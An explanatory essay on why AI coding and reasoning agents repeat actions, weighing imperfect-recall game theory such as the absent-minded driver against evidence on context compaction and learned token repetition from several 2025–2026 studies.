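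Agents usually reason before they act, while the models in the investment and moral-ranking studies had to answer immediately. Reasoning might make choices more stable, but it evidently doesn't guarantee stability. DeepSeek-R1 14B reasons before answering and still had the highest count of orderings on the moral dilemmas.

A model's answers to isolated questions can be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Abels and colleagues estimated three models' preferences from 15 choice tests, ten established and five newly designed, which measured how much the models cared about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. These estimates did not consistently predict how the same models played games in which those goals conflicted. Estimates from one game did help predict play in the others, so the models' choices had some stable structure that the isolated questions did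 not capture.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that a model's choices across separate prompts are bound to be intransitive, because it picks likely words rather than the action with the highest expected value. Sampling alone can produce cycles. If a model is asked in separate contexts and picks A over B, B over C and A over C with 60% probability each, its three answers form a cycle 24% of the time.

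But Goldstein allows that a model may avoid this within one conversation, where it can see what it has already chosen. He distinguishes the "agent of the model" from the "agent of the context", which lasts only as long as the context does. A coding agent with its full history would be an agent of the context, so evidence from separate prompts may overstate how incoherent such an agent is. Compaction makes this less clear because it replaces much of the context partway through a run.

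No published study appears to have measured whether an agent's preference between two approaches reverses during a run while its evidence stays the same. Bogdanov and colleagues followed choices over time, but their agents couldn't go back. Jiang and colleagues recorded agents restoring code that they had deleted, but only between new requests from the user. There is also no measured value for the chance that a coding agent's preference changes from one step to the next, which was set at 42% in the invented example.

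## The view that loops are reasonable conduct for an agent that forgets

An agent that has lost a test result may be right to run the test again. On this view, many loops come from stable preferences and sensible choices, and the only problem is that the agent can't tell what it has already done.

Game theorists call this condition imperfect recall. The decision-maker has lost information it once had, or a record of its own actions. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) separates two forms of it. A forgetful agent has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, as when a coding agent knows it ran the tests but not how many failed. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has made the decision at all, as when a coding agent doesn't know whether it ran the tests.

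This can apply even to software, which could store everything. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that designers often have reasons to make AI agents forget, such as privacy, and that such forgetting is easier to model than human forgetting because it follows predictable rules. Compaction fits this description, since the scaffold's code determines when it happens and which messages it replaces.

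### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver going home from a bar must take the second exit off a highway. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

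A fixed rule will never get him home, because he would have to drive on at one exit and turn off at the other. Always turning off gives him 0 and always driving on gives him 1. Suppose instead that he drives on with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a weighted coin therefore beats the best fixed rule by a third.

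Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can do better than every fixed rule only if the agent is absent-minded. For an agent that is merely forgetful, some fixed rule is always at least as good, and randomising can do harm. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty taker who picks left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and picks again just before the kick. The shot works only if the two choices match. If we ignore the goalkeeper, a player who always picks left always matches, while one who tosses a coin each time matches half the time. A coding agent that has forgotten which of two equally good fixes it started could likewise avoid switching by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the fix that changes fewer files.

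### Judging the plan or judging each decision

Before he sets out, the driver's best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that he will want to change this plan when he reaches an exit, even though he always knew he would reach one.

Under the plan, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the probability that he is now at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. If he could choose a new p for this exit and any later one, it would be worth 4p − 3p² at the first exit and 4 − 3p at the second. The average is

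(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He would now rather turn off with probability 2/3, twice as often as he planned. But a driver who follows that rule should also be more confident that he is at the first exit, which changes the calculation again. The only rule that survives this process is to drive on with probability 4/9. As a plan, that rule is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he started with.

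Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver's considerations differ between planning and acting, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only his choice at that exit, even though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other.

Suppose, then, that he assumes he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Turning off now is worth 4 if he is at the second exit and 0 if he is at the first, or 1.6 on average. Driving on is worth 1 at the second exit and 2 at the first, where it gives him a one-in-three chance of getting home and a two-in-three chance of reaching the motel. Driving on therefore also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route.

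Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, finds this unsatisfying. If every option is worth 1.6, the driver has no reason to pick 2/3 over anything else, so it is unclear how he can be certain of picking it at the other exit. Schwarz would change the driver's beliefs instead. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone faces the same situation once or twice. Each time he faced it, Schwarz's driver would give the "once" case a probability of one half, although it accounts for only a third of the occasions. With such beliefs, the calculation at the exit matches the plan.

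Piccione and Rubinstein show that a person with such beliefs can lose money on average. In the coin example, the person would accept a bet that pays $1.10 in the "once" case and loses $1 otherwise, since it looks worth 5 cents. But in the "twice" case they accept it twice and lose $2, so they lose 45 cents on average. Their preferences are stable, and they lose because they count a situation they will meet twice as if they met it once. They would have refused the bet if they had counted each occasion.

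In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumption as plausible but not as the only one possible. They imagine that the driver runs a program at every exit to compute his rule. Each time, he can accept its output or replace the program with one that applies a different probability from then on. A driver who can do this controls his later behaviour, and the original plan no longer looks best to him at an exit.

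A language-model agent resembles this program, because the scaffold runs the same model at every step. If the scaffold lets the model leave an instruction that it will read at later steps, the model has some control over its later choices. Otherwise it is in the position that Aumann, Hart and Perry describe, and it has no reason to depart from the best plan.

Someone designing an agent would naturally judge its plan, and Piccione and Rubinstein also regard commitment to the best plan as the right norm. But Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even when the agent can't tell any of its decisions apart and makes at most three of them. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan efficiently.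 An agent that forgets may therefore behave imperfectly even if it reasons well about its situation.

### When repeating a check is reasonable

Suppose a coding agent is ready to submit but can't tell whether it has run the full test suite. It believes with probability q that it has. Running the suite costs 1, and submitting untested code costs 20. Running it again therefore costs 1 for certain, while skipping it costs 20(1 − q) on average. The agent should run the tests whenever

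1 < 20(1 − q), or q < 0.95

Even if the agent is 90% sure that it has tested the code, another run carries a penalty of 1 and skipping it carries an expected penalty of 2. Running the test again is therefore the right choice given what the agent knows, though it might look pointless to someone reading the complete log.

If the test run leaves no record, the agent soon has only the information it started with. It repeats the same calculation, gets the same answer, and may run the tests again and again until it reaches its step limit.

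That calculation leaves out the agent's forgetting, which the agent could know about. Suppose its rule is to run the tests every time, and it has room to face this choice 50 times. On 49 of those occasions it has already tested the code, so q is 0.98 and it should submit. But if its rule were to submit, it would do so on the first occasion, with the code untested, so like the driver it has no good fixed rule.

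It can do better by running the tests with probability r each time. It then submits untested code with probability 1 − r and runs the tests r/(1 − r) times on average, so its expected cost is

20(1 − r) + r/(1 − r)

The best value of r is 1 − 1/√20, or about 0.78. The agent then runs the tests 3.5 times on average and still submits untested code 22% of the time, for an expected loss of 7.9. An agent with a record would run the tests once, for a loss of 1.

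Aumann, Hart and Perry's method for judging a single decision also supports this rule. An agent that follows the rule has already run the tests on 78% of the occasions when it faces the choice. Submitting therefore has an expected loss of 20 × 0.22, or about 4.5. Running the tests has the same expected loss, made up of 1 now and an average of 3.5 from later runs that the agent won't know are unnecessary. The threshold of 0.95 was too high because it included the loss from only one repeat, and a repeat that leaves no record tends to lead to more.

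Forgetting can therefore justify a few redundant checks, but not an endless series. The checks are sequentially incoherent only if the agent could have chosen a better series of actions. An agent with no record couldn't have chosen to check exactly once, so three or four checks are not incoherent. Fifty checks are incoherent if the agent could have known that it forgets, because it could then have used the randomising rule.

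Looping is less reasonable when an agent can keep notes. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no external memory aid. If he could put a mark on the dashboard at the first exit, he would get home every time. Coding agents can usually write to files, so an agent that could have noted "full suite passed" and reread the note has a weaker excuse for testing the same code five times.

### Why a fixed rule can cycle

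A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. Fox and colleagues mention such policies as a case where a model has to allow for imperfect recall.

If neither the rule nor the environment is random, the state after each step depends only on the state before it. If the environment has N possible states, a run of N steps must visit at least one of them twice. After the second visit, the agent repeats everything it did after the first, so if it hasn't finished within N steps, it never will.

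Each part of such a rule can look sensible, as in the date-parser run. Suppose the agent sees only the current code and test results. One test fails with fix A in place, so it tries fix B. Three tests then fail, so it goes back to fix A. Both responses are good debugging the first time. The agent repeats them because its observation contains no record that it has already tried B. Wang-Lin and colleagues' model, which kept changing l − k + 1 to l − k and back, was in this position.

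Randomness can end the loop, though it can be slow. If the agent has a 10% chance of examining the remaining failure each time it sees fix A, it will on average switch to B and back nine times before it does so. At 4 steps per switch, those 18 switches waste 72 steps.

Chen and colleagues tried something similar by sampling their agent's actions with some randomness instead of greedy decoding. The share of tasks it solved rose from 25.1% to 29.3%, but the share of runs with a loop also rose, from 57.3% to 63.3%. They ran the random version only once, on 300 tasks, so either change could be due to chance. The result provides no evidence that ordinary sampling prevents repetition.

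### How much compaction adds to looping

Most agents can see some of their history, so if the memory view is right, they should loop more as the scaffold removes more of it. Chen and colleagues tested this on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 300 tasks with a limit of 30 rounds, and varied how long the history could grow before the scaffold summarised it.

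| History available to the agent | Runs with at least one loop |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summarised above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |

With the 4,096-token limit, loops made up 24.8% of the agent's actions, compared with 6.6% with the full history.

Runs with compaction were also a little longer, averaging 15 steps compared with 12, which gave agents more opportunities to loop. But agents with compaction still looped more at the same point in a run. At steps 11 to 15, 32.8% of actions were loops with compaction, compared with 11.3% without.

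Compaction had a similar effect on most of the other models that Chen and colleagues tested. For Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with a loop rose from 26.0% to 38.5%. They also tested three of Google's Gemini models with a lower limit of 1,400 tokens, because those models' runs were shorter. On tasks long enough to trigger compaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs without compaction and 61.9% of runs with it.

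Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, looping in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with compaction. Forgetting can't explain the loops that occurred with the full history, and compaction made almost no difference to how often the model looped.

Compaction increased exact repetition more than anything else. Chen and colleagues also counted cases in which the agent called the same tool with one set of arguments, then another, then the first again. This is the closest thing in their data to switching back and forth between approaches. These cases made up 0.4% of actions with the full history and 0.3% with compaction. They are too rare for a firm conclusion, but they show no sign that forgetting causes reversals as it does plain repeats.

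The limits in these experiments are very low. A single long test log can exceed 4,096 tokens, and scaffolds for long coding tasks usually keep far more. The results show that removing history can cause loops, but not how many it causes in ordinary use.

### Removing the record of one call

Comparing whole runs leaves some doubt about the cause, because compaction changes many things at once. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they changed only one record.

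They selected 300 moments from 253 CodeGym tasks, all after compaction and just before the agent chose its next action. They fixed this selection before querying the model, and included both runs that later looped and runs that didn't. For each moment they prepared two versions of the history, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each.

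The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was removed. After adjusting for the mix of looping and loop-free runs, the difference is 44.3 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a missing record can cause a repeat. An agent that has lost all trace of a call sees much the same situation as before the call, so if it is consistent, it should often make the same choice. In this experiment, stable preferences and lost memory would be enough to produce a loop.

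In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues tested what the record needs to contain. They took 150 moments at which the agent had looped and rewrote the record of the earlier call in several ways, keeping the contexts the same length.

| What the context contained about the earlier call | How often the model repeated it |
|---|---|
| The original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line stating both | 17.6% |
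| The same statement inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| Nothing | 43.3% |

One line worked almost as well as the original. The result alone was nearly as effective, so the model seems to avoid repeating a call mainly because it already has the answer, and less because it has a record of making the call.

The model also repeated calls more often when repeating them was useful. In another set of tests, Chen and colleagues included 80 moments at which the same call had earlier returned a different result, so making it again was reasonable. When the model could see the full record, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at these moments, compared with 16.5% at moments where the original run had looped. A note saying that the model had proposed a call but not made it had no effect on how often it then made the call. A reasonable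 agent would behave the same way, since proposing a call yields no information.

### The cost of avoiding repeats without a record

An agent without a record can always avoid loops by doing less, and Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case this is the only way. If compaction has given two histories the same context, the agent can't tell them apart, so it can't refuse a call in the history that already contains it and still make that call in the other.

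Let δ be the lowest probability, over all the calls the agent makes after compaction, that a call is a repeat given what the agent can see. If it makes W such calls per task on average, at least δW of them will be loops. To keep the average number of loops at or below ε, it therefore needs

W ≤ ε/δ

If every call has at least a 20% chance of being a repeat, an agent can keep to an average of half a loop per task only by making no more than 2.5 calls, on average, after compaction. An agent may therefore have a low loop rate because it gives up early, just as the agent in the testing example could avoid redundant test runs by submitting untested code. The only other way to reduce loops is to lower δ, which requires a better record or better use of the existing one.

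### Renewed exploration after compaction

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do immediately after compaction. It used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. The apps keep their data, so the agent can look up most of what it has forgotten. MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model released in June 2026, served as the agent and also wrote the summaries.

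The researchers restored the apps to their exact state at 590 moments of compaction and ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. The agent still had its recent steps in full in some continuations, and had the new summary and the latest exchange in the others. With the summary, the agent's first action produced about 11 more errors or refusals per 100 continuations and repeated an earlier call about 3 more times per 100. The difference in repeated calls grew at the second action.

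Min and colleagues call this "regressive exploration". The order of events is consistent with a reasonable agent that has forgotten something. The agent tries to carry on, an action fails because the summary omits a detail or gets it wrong, and the agent looks the detail up again. These repeats give the agent information it no longer has, even if the complete log already contains it. The counts aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' loop rates, because Min and colleagues count repeated calls regardless of what they return.

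They also measured how much of the recent steps' influence a summary preserves. They sampled the agent's next action 24 times from several versions of the same history, and calculated how far the agent's choices under each version shifted from those it made with the full history. Keeping the recent steps word for word after an older summary gave a shift of 0.149. Summarising them gave 0.233, and leaving them out gave 0.289. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the difference that the recent steps made.

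Summaries also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. Min and colleagues took the last decision of each run and sampled what the agent would do under a 2,000-token limit. It ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary and 66.6% with the full history. An agent that can't tell it has finished may redo or damage completed work, although the researchers didn't carry out the sampled actions.

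In the same test, losing more history did not always do more harm. When everything but the agent's most recent messages was deleted, it ended the task in 77.2% of samples, more often than with the full history. It still had an exact record of what it had just done. The researchers say that their experiments don't fully separate the effects of information missing from a summary, information the summary distorts, and information the agent fails to use.

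Better summaries can help considerably. Min and colleagues compared summaries by the errors and repeated calls that followed them, then had a model rewrite the summarising instructions to favour the better ones. On 168 test tasks, this raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compaction. The same rewritten instructions raised another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% without compaction. Much of Kimi's trouble evidently came from poor summaries, which supports attributing these failures to the record rather than to the agent's preferences.

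### Whether loops cause failure

Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops under compaction in six models, and the runs with loops failed more often in all six. The table shows results for three of these models.

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

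Task difficulty could again explain part of this association, especially under compaction, because hard tasks take longer and so trigger compaction more often.

Results from training agents not to loop suggest that the harm from looping varies by model. After such training, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3%. Most of Qwen3-8B's failures apparently had causes other than looping, though the training also led it to answer much sooner, which could have prevented some successes.

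### Loops with the record in view

The simplest evidence that forgetting isn't the whole explanation is that 29.0% of full-history runs contained a loop. Chen and colleagues reconstructed what the agent could see at each step in runs with compaction, and found much the same. In 25.2% of all runs, the agent repeated a call even though the call and its result were still in its context word for word. In another 32.1%, the scaffold had summarised every call that the agent repeated.

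The share of runs with a visible repeat is close to the rate for agents that keep everything, so compaction seems to have added a second group of loops to an existing one. The memory view explains the added group well, but more than two-fifths of the looping runs with compaction contain at least one repeat that the view doesn't explain.

If the missing record were the only problem, explicit lists of past actions should have prevented many of the additional looping runs. Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of summary that kept such lists. With the ordinary summary, 57.3% of runs looped. The rate was 52.0% with a trace of the calls the agent had made, 54.0% with added warnings about past actions, and 62.7% with a ledger of actions already tried. Each alternative was run only once on 300 tasks, and none of these differences is clearly more than chance. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 64.4% of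 the runs that triggered compaction looped with a structured trace, compared with 47.1% with the ordinary summary.

This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which a single line about an earlier call cut repeats from 43.3% to 17.6%. Part of the explanation may be that small risks add up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating its latest call at each of 12 steps, about 33% of its runs would contain a repeat. A real agent can also repeat older calls. A record may therefore prevent most repeats at any one step and still leave many runs with at least one.

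Records also seem to lose their effect as more text follows them. When Chen and colleagues tested the model immediately after it had made a call, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples. At the later point where the original run had looped, it repeated the call in 16.5% of samples, although the record was still there in full. Some of this rise is due to selection, because the researchers chose the later points for the loops that had occurred there.

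A defender of the memory view could describe this as forgetting too. Piccione and Rubinstein allow that imperfect recall may reflect a failure to draw the right inference, as when a driver has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but can't work out that he is at the seventeenth. An agent with a long context might similarly have the record but fail to connect it with its next call.

Extending the idea this far removes most of the excuse for repeating a call. The agent in the testing example was right to repeat its check because it could not know it had already run it. An agent whose context contains both the call and the result has enough information to set q close to 1. If nothing has changed since the earlier call, repeating it is a mistake given that information.

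## The view that loops are learned repetition rather than choice

Language models sometimes repeat themselves even when they have no tools to use and all the earlier text is still in their context. If an agent's loops come from the same learned tendency, a repeated action is little evidence of what the agent prefers or remembers. The loop would still waste steps, but the cause would be what the model has learned to write next rather than how it ranks its options.

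Repetition can occur at three levels, and the evidence that it is a learned habit is much stronger for some than for others. At the token level, a model repeats the same stretch of text over and over. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open-weight model, a contest problem about sorting pairs of letters into two-letter words. The model ended up restating that the word is the two letters in order, and never stopped.

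A model can also repeat its reasoning in different words. The same model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. A mistake led it to conclude that the last digit was 0, which is not an allowed digit. It noticed the contradiction and started again, but it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times.

An agent can repeat a decision while receiving new observations between steps. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, asked GPT-5.5 on which of four exchanges mining firms had the highest average market value. It normally answered within seven calls. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by its ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it.

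Token-level repetition is the oldest of these problems. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the bland, repetitive text that models write when software favours the most likely continuation. Other researchers lowered the probability of tokens already used, or trained models not to repeat themselves. In 2023, Li and colleagues linked the problem to repetition in the training data. The problem became less severe as data improved and models grew, but returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

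### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 word pieces at least 20 times.

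This rule is strict to avoid flagging harmless repetition. Requiring only ten repeats of a ten-piece sequence would have flagged 49% of responses from the model QwQ-32B at temperature 0, compared with 4% under the stricter rule. Nearly all the extra responses that the researchers inspected were harmless, such as those that reused an algebraic expression.

| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
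|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and all looped less as the temperature rose. Within each family, larger models looped less.

The last three rows are the most informative because the OpenThinker3 models are distilled students of QwQ-32B, meaning they were trained on text it wrote. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest, so difficulty also matters.

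They also cut off the letter-pairing response just before its final loop and had both models continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. With sampling at temperature 0.7, a useful insight into the problem appeared in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations, compared with one of the student's.

### An easy cycle and a hard next step

Pipis and colleagues' first explanation is that a student may learn an easy, useless action better than the correct one. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The student can easily learn to restate a fact, because this fits almost any context. But the correct step differs between problems, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps is right.

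Training rewards the student for giving high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. If the student can't tell the five steps apart, it does best by matching how often each action appears overall. It gives restating a probability of 0.3 and each of the five steps 0.7/5, or 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, although the teacher's most likely action was the correct step. Because restating a fact changes nothing, the student is likely to pick it again.

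In general, if the easy action has probability p and the student confuses the correct one with others in a group of n, the student's probabilities are

p for the easy action and (1 − p)/n for each of the n steps.

The easy action ranks first whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.3, three candidate steps are enough. Even if the teacher takes the easy action only 10% of the time, it ranks first once there are ten candidate steps.

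The student spreads its probability over the steps it can't tell apart, which leaves the easy action with the highest probability. Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but it doesn't require the student to have any attitude to risk.

The researchers tested the idea by training a small model on walks through a network. A start point leads to a hub with five paths out, one of which leads to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When they shortened the paths, which made the correct one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

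### What a higher temperature can and cannot fix

At temperature T, a model picks each option with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. The table applies this to the proof example.

| Temperature | Restates a fact | Takes the correct step | Takes one of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
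| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

A higher temperature breaks the loop, but mostly by sending the student down wrong paths. The student never learned to tell the correct step from the wrong ones, so no temperature makes the correct step more likely than any one of the wrong steps. A perfect student would take the correct step 70% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

In a version of the network experiment where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, this wandering at temperature 1 made the model's walks 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The model reached the goal within its limit 72% of the time, while a perfect learner almost always did. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer answers than their teacher, even at high temperatures. For an agent, each wrong path would use up steps and might damage files.

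### Errors that persist from one attempt to the next

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the network, each training walk took one of the five paths at random and went back to the start after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the start.

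Greedy decoding turned these small errors into loops. The model visited its most-used path 11.8 times in an average walk and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, and its second choice on 60%. If its errors had been independent between visits, both figures would have been about 20%.

The model's copying of its own past choices can't fully explain this pattern. Under greedy decoding, the model never takes its second choice, so its history has no record of it to copy. The errors must come partly from the probabilities the model has learned.

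Raising the temperature works well in this case. The model reached the goal about 99% of the time at every positive temperature tested, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Giving a path a probability of 25% instead of 20% hardly matters if the model samples its choices. The model also stopped revisiting paths, even under greedy decoding, when its training walks favoured untried paths.

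A coding agent with this flaw would respond to a failed test by returning to a diagnosis that had already failed, as the student did with the divisibility problem. Unstable preferences could make an agent switch back and forth, but this agent's ranking of the possible diagnoses would be stable. It would fail because new evidence didn't change that ranking enough.

### How a loop strengthens itself

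Once a model has repeated itself for a while, it becomes more likely to continue. In the two contest responses described above, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the final loop went on.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first version of the network by making one in every thousand training examples a walk that only looped between the start and the hub. After several loops, the trained model's probability of looping again rose towards 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34, and the success rate halved.

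A good predictor of such data should behave this way. In an ordinary training walk, going from the start to the hub and straight back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while in a looping walk it is certain. After five such circuits, the odds that the walk is looping are about 0.001 × (1/0.21)⁵, or 2.4 to 1. Another circuit is then the correct prediction for the next piece of text, but this prediction also determines where the model goes.

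Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked for signs of this process inside reasoning models. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when predicting the next. Most of it went to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once the recent text consisted of repetition, the repeated tokens received more and more attention. They argue that this keeps the loop going, but they measured attention without changing it, so it could also be a result of the loop.

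### Repetition of meaning before repetition of text

Duan and colleagues also built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The loops repeat either digits or statements. Models of every type produced digit loops, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. They appeared in 45% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and in fewer than 3% from each model without reasoning training. Closed models looped much less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, produced loops of either kind in about 5% of responses.

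Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues' results. Much of the conflict disappears when statement loops are considered separately from digit loops. The rate of statement loops falls from 45% to 36% between the 7B and 32B models in the distilled Qwen family, and from 10% to 4% between the 8B and 32B models in the Qwen3 family, while digit loops show no such decline.

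To see how statement loops begin, the researchers represented each sentence by the model's average internal activity while writing it, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups. In the example they show, the model began cycling through the same few groups before it started repeating sentences word for word. A burst of sentences starting with words such as "But" or "Wait" often came before the exact repetition, as the model kept retrying a problem it couldn't solve.

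Their early-warning method uses this delay. A classifier gives sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher the more the model's activity resembles a loop. The method then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal responses, so the total grows only when scores stay unusually high. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, the method caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average 36–51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses, but loops are usually much rarer. If 5% of responses looped, about six in seven alarms would be false even at the lowest false-alarm rate.

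### The case that action loops have the same origin

After 20 steps, an agent's context may contain 20 tool calls in the same format, all written by the model. If the model tends to continue patterns, each repetition of an action would make another repetition more likely.

Parts of language models called induction heads could cause this kind of repetition. They find an earlier passage that matches the current text and copy what followed it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports earlier findings that disabling these heads removes most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes repetitive output as an uncontrolled form of this ability.

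*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, arguing that models imitate their own earlier responses as if they were good examples, even when those responses were poor. Its evidence is a pattern called diagonal attention, in which a model writing a new response attends to the corresponding positions in its earlier ones. Training that reduced this pattern left attention to the user's messages and the standing instructions almost unchanged.

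*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) shows the effect on choices in a simpler experiment, in which models chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. The more often one option appeared in the context, the more certain Gemma2 2B became of choosing it, even when its reward was low. The much larger Gemma2 27B mostly lacked this bias and became less certain as an option was repeated.

The easy-cycle explanation also fits coding agents well. Rerunning the tests makes sense in almost any debugging context, while the right edit depends on the bug. If an agent gives rerunning the tests a probability of 0.3 and each of five possible edits 0.14, greedy decoding will choose the rerun, even though the edits have a combined probability of 0.7. This could account for loops in which the earlier call and its result are still visible, which lost memory can't explain.

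If loops are learned repetition rather than choice, making the next useful step easier to find should reduce them. Sourati and colleagues gave data agents a description of the available files and tables, and every type of agent they studied repeated actions less often. The agents also made 22–30% fewer calls, so they had fewer chances to loop.

Loops also become more common as the record of past actions grows. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the full history, 2.3% of the first five steps were loops, compared with 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. But a later step has more previous calls it could match, and runs that last that long tend to involve harder tasks.

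### Why tool results weaken the comparison

In a token-level loop, the model reads only its own output, whereas an agent reads a tool result between actions, and that result may give it a reason to do something else.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether an agent copies an action because it appears in the context. Simple copying would make a call more likely when it is in the context, but their model repeated calls much less often in that case. They also took the first loop in each of 150 runs and varied what the context contained about the call.

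| What the context contained | How often the model made the call |
|---|---|
| The history before the call was first made | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the model had proposed the call | 73.9% |
| The same, plus a note of the proposal and what the call would return | 29.0% |
| The full record of the call and its result | 16.5% |

Mentioning the call without its result had no effect, which counts against the idea that loops start through simple copying. The experiment doesn't test whether each repeat makes the next more likely, because the researchers used only the first repeat in each run. An agent with ten identical calls in its context might behave differently.

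Chen and colleagues' agent also showed little of the near-certainty seen in token-level loops. At 250 points where a loop had occurred, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the repeated action and to the action that later broke the loop. The loop-breaking action had the higher probability about half the time.

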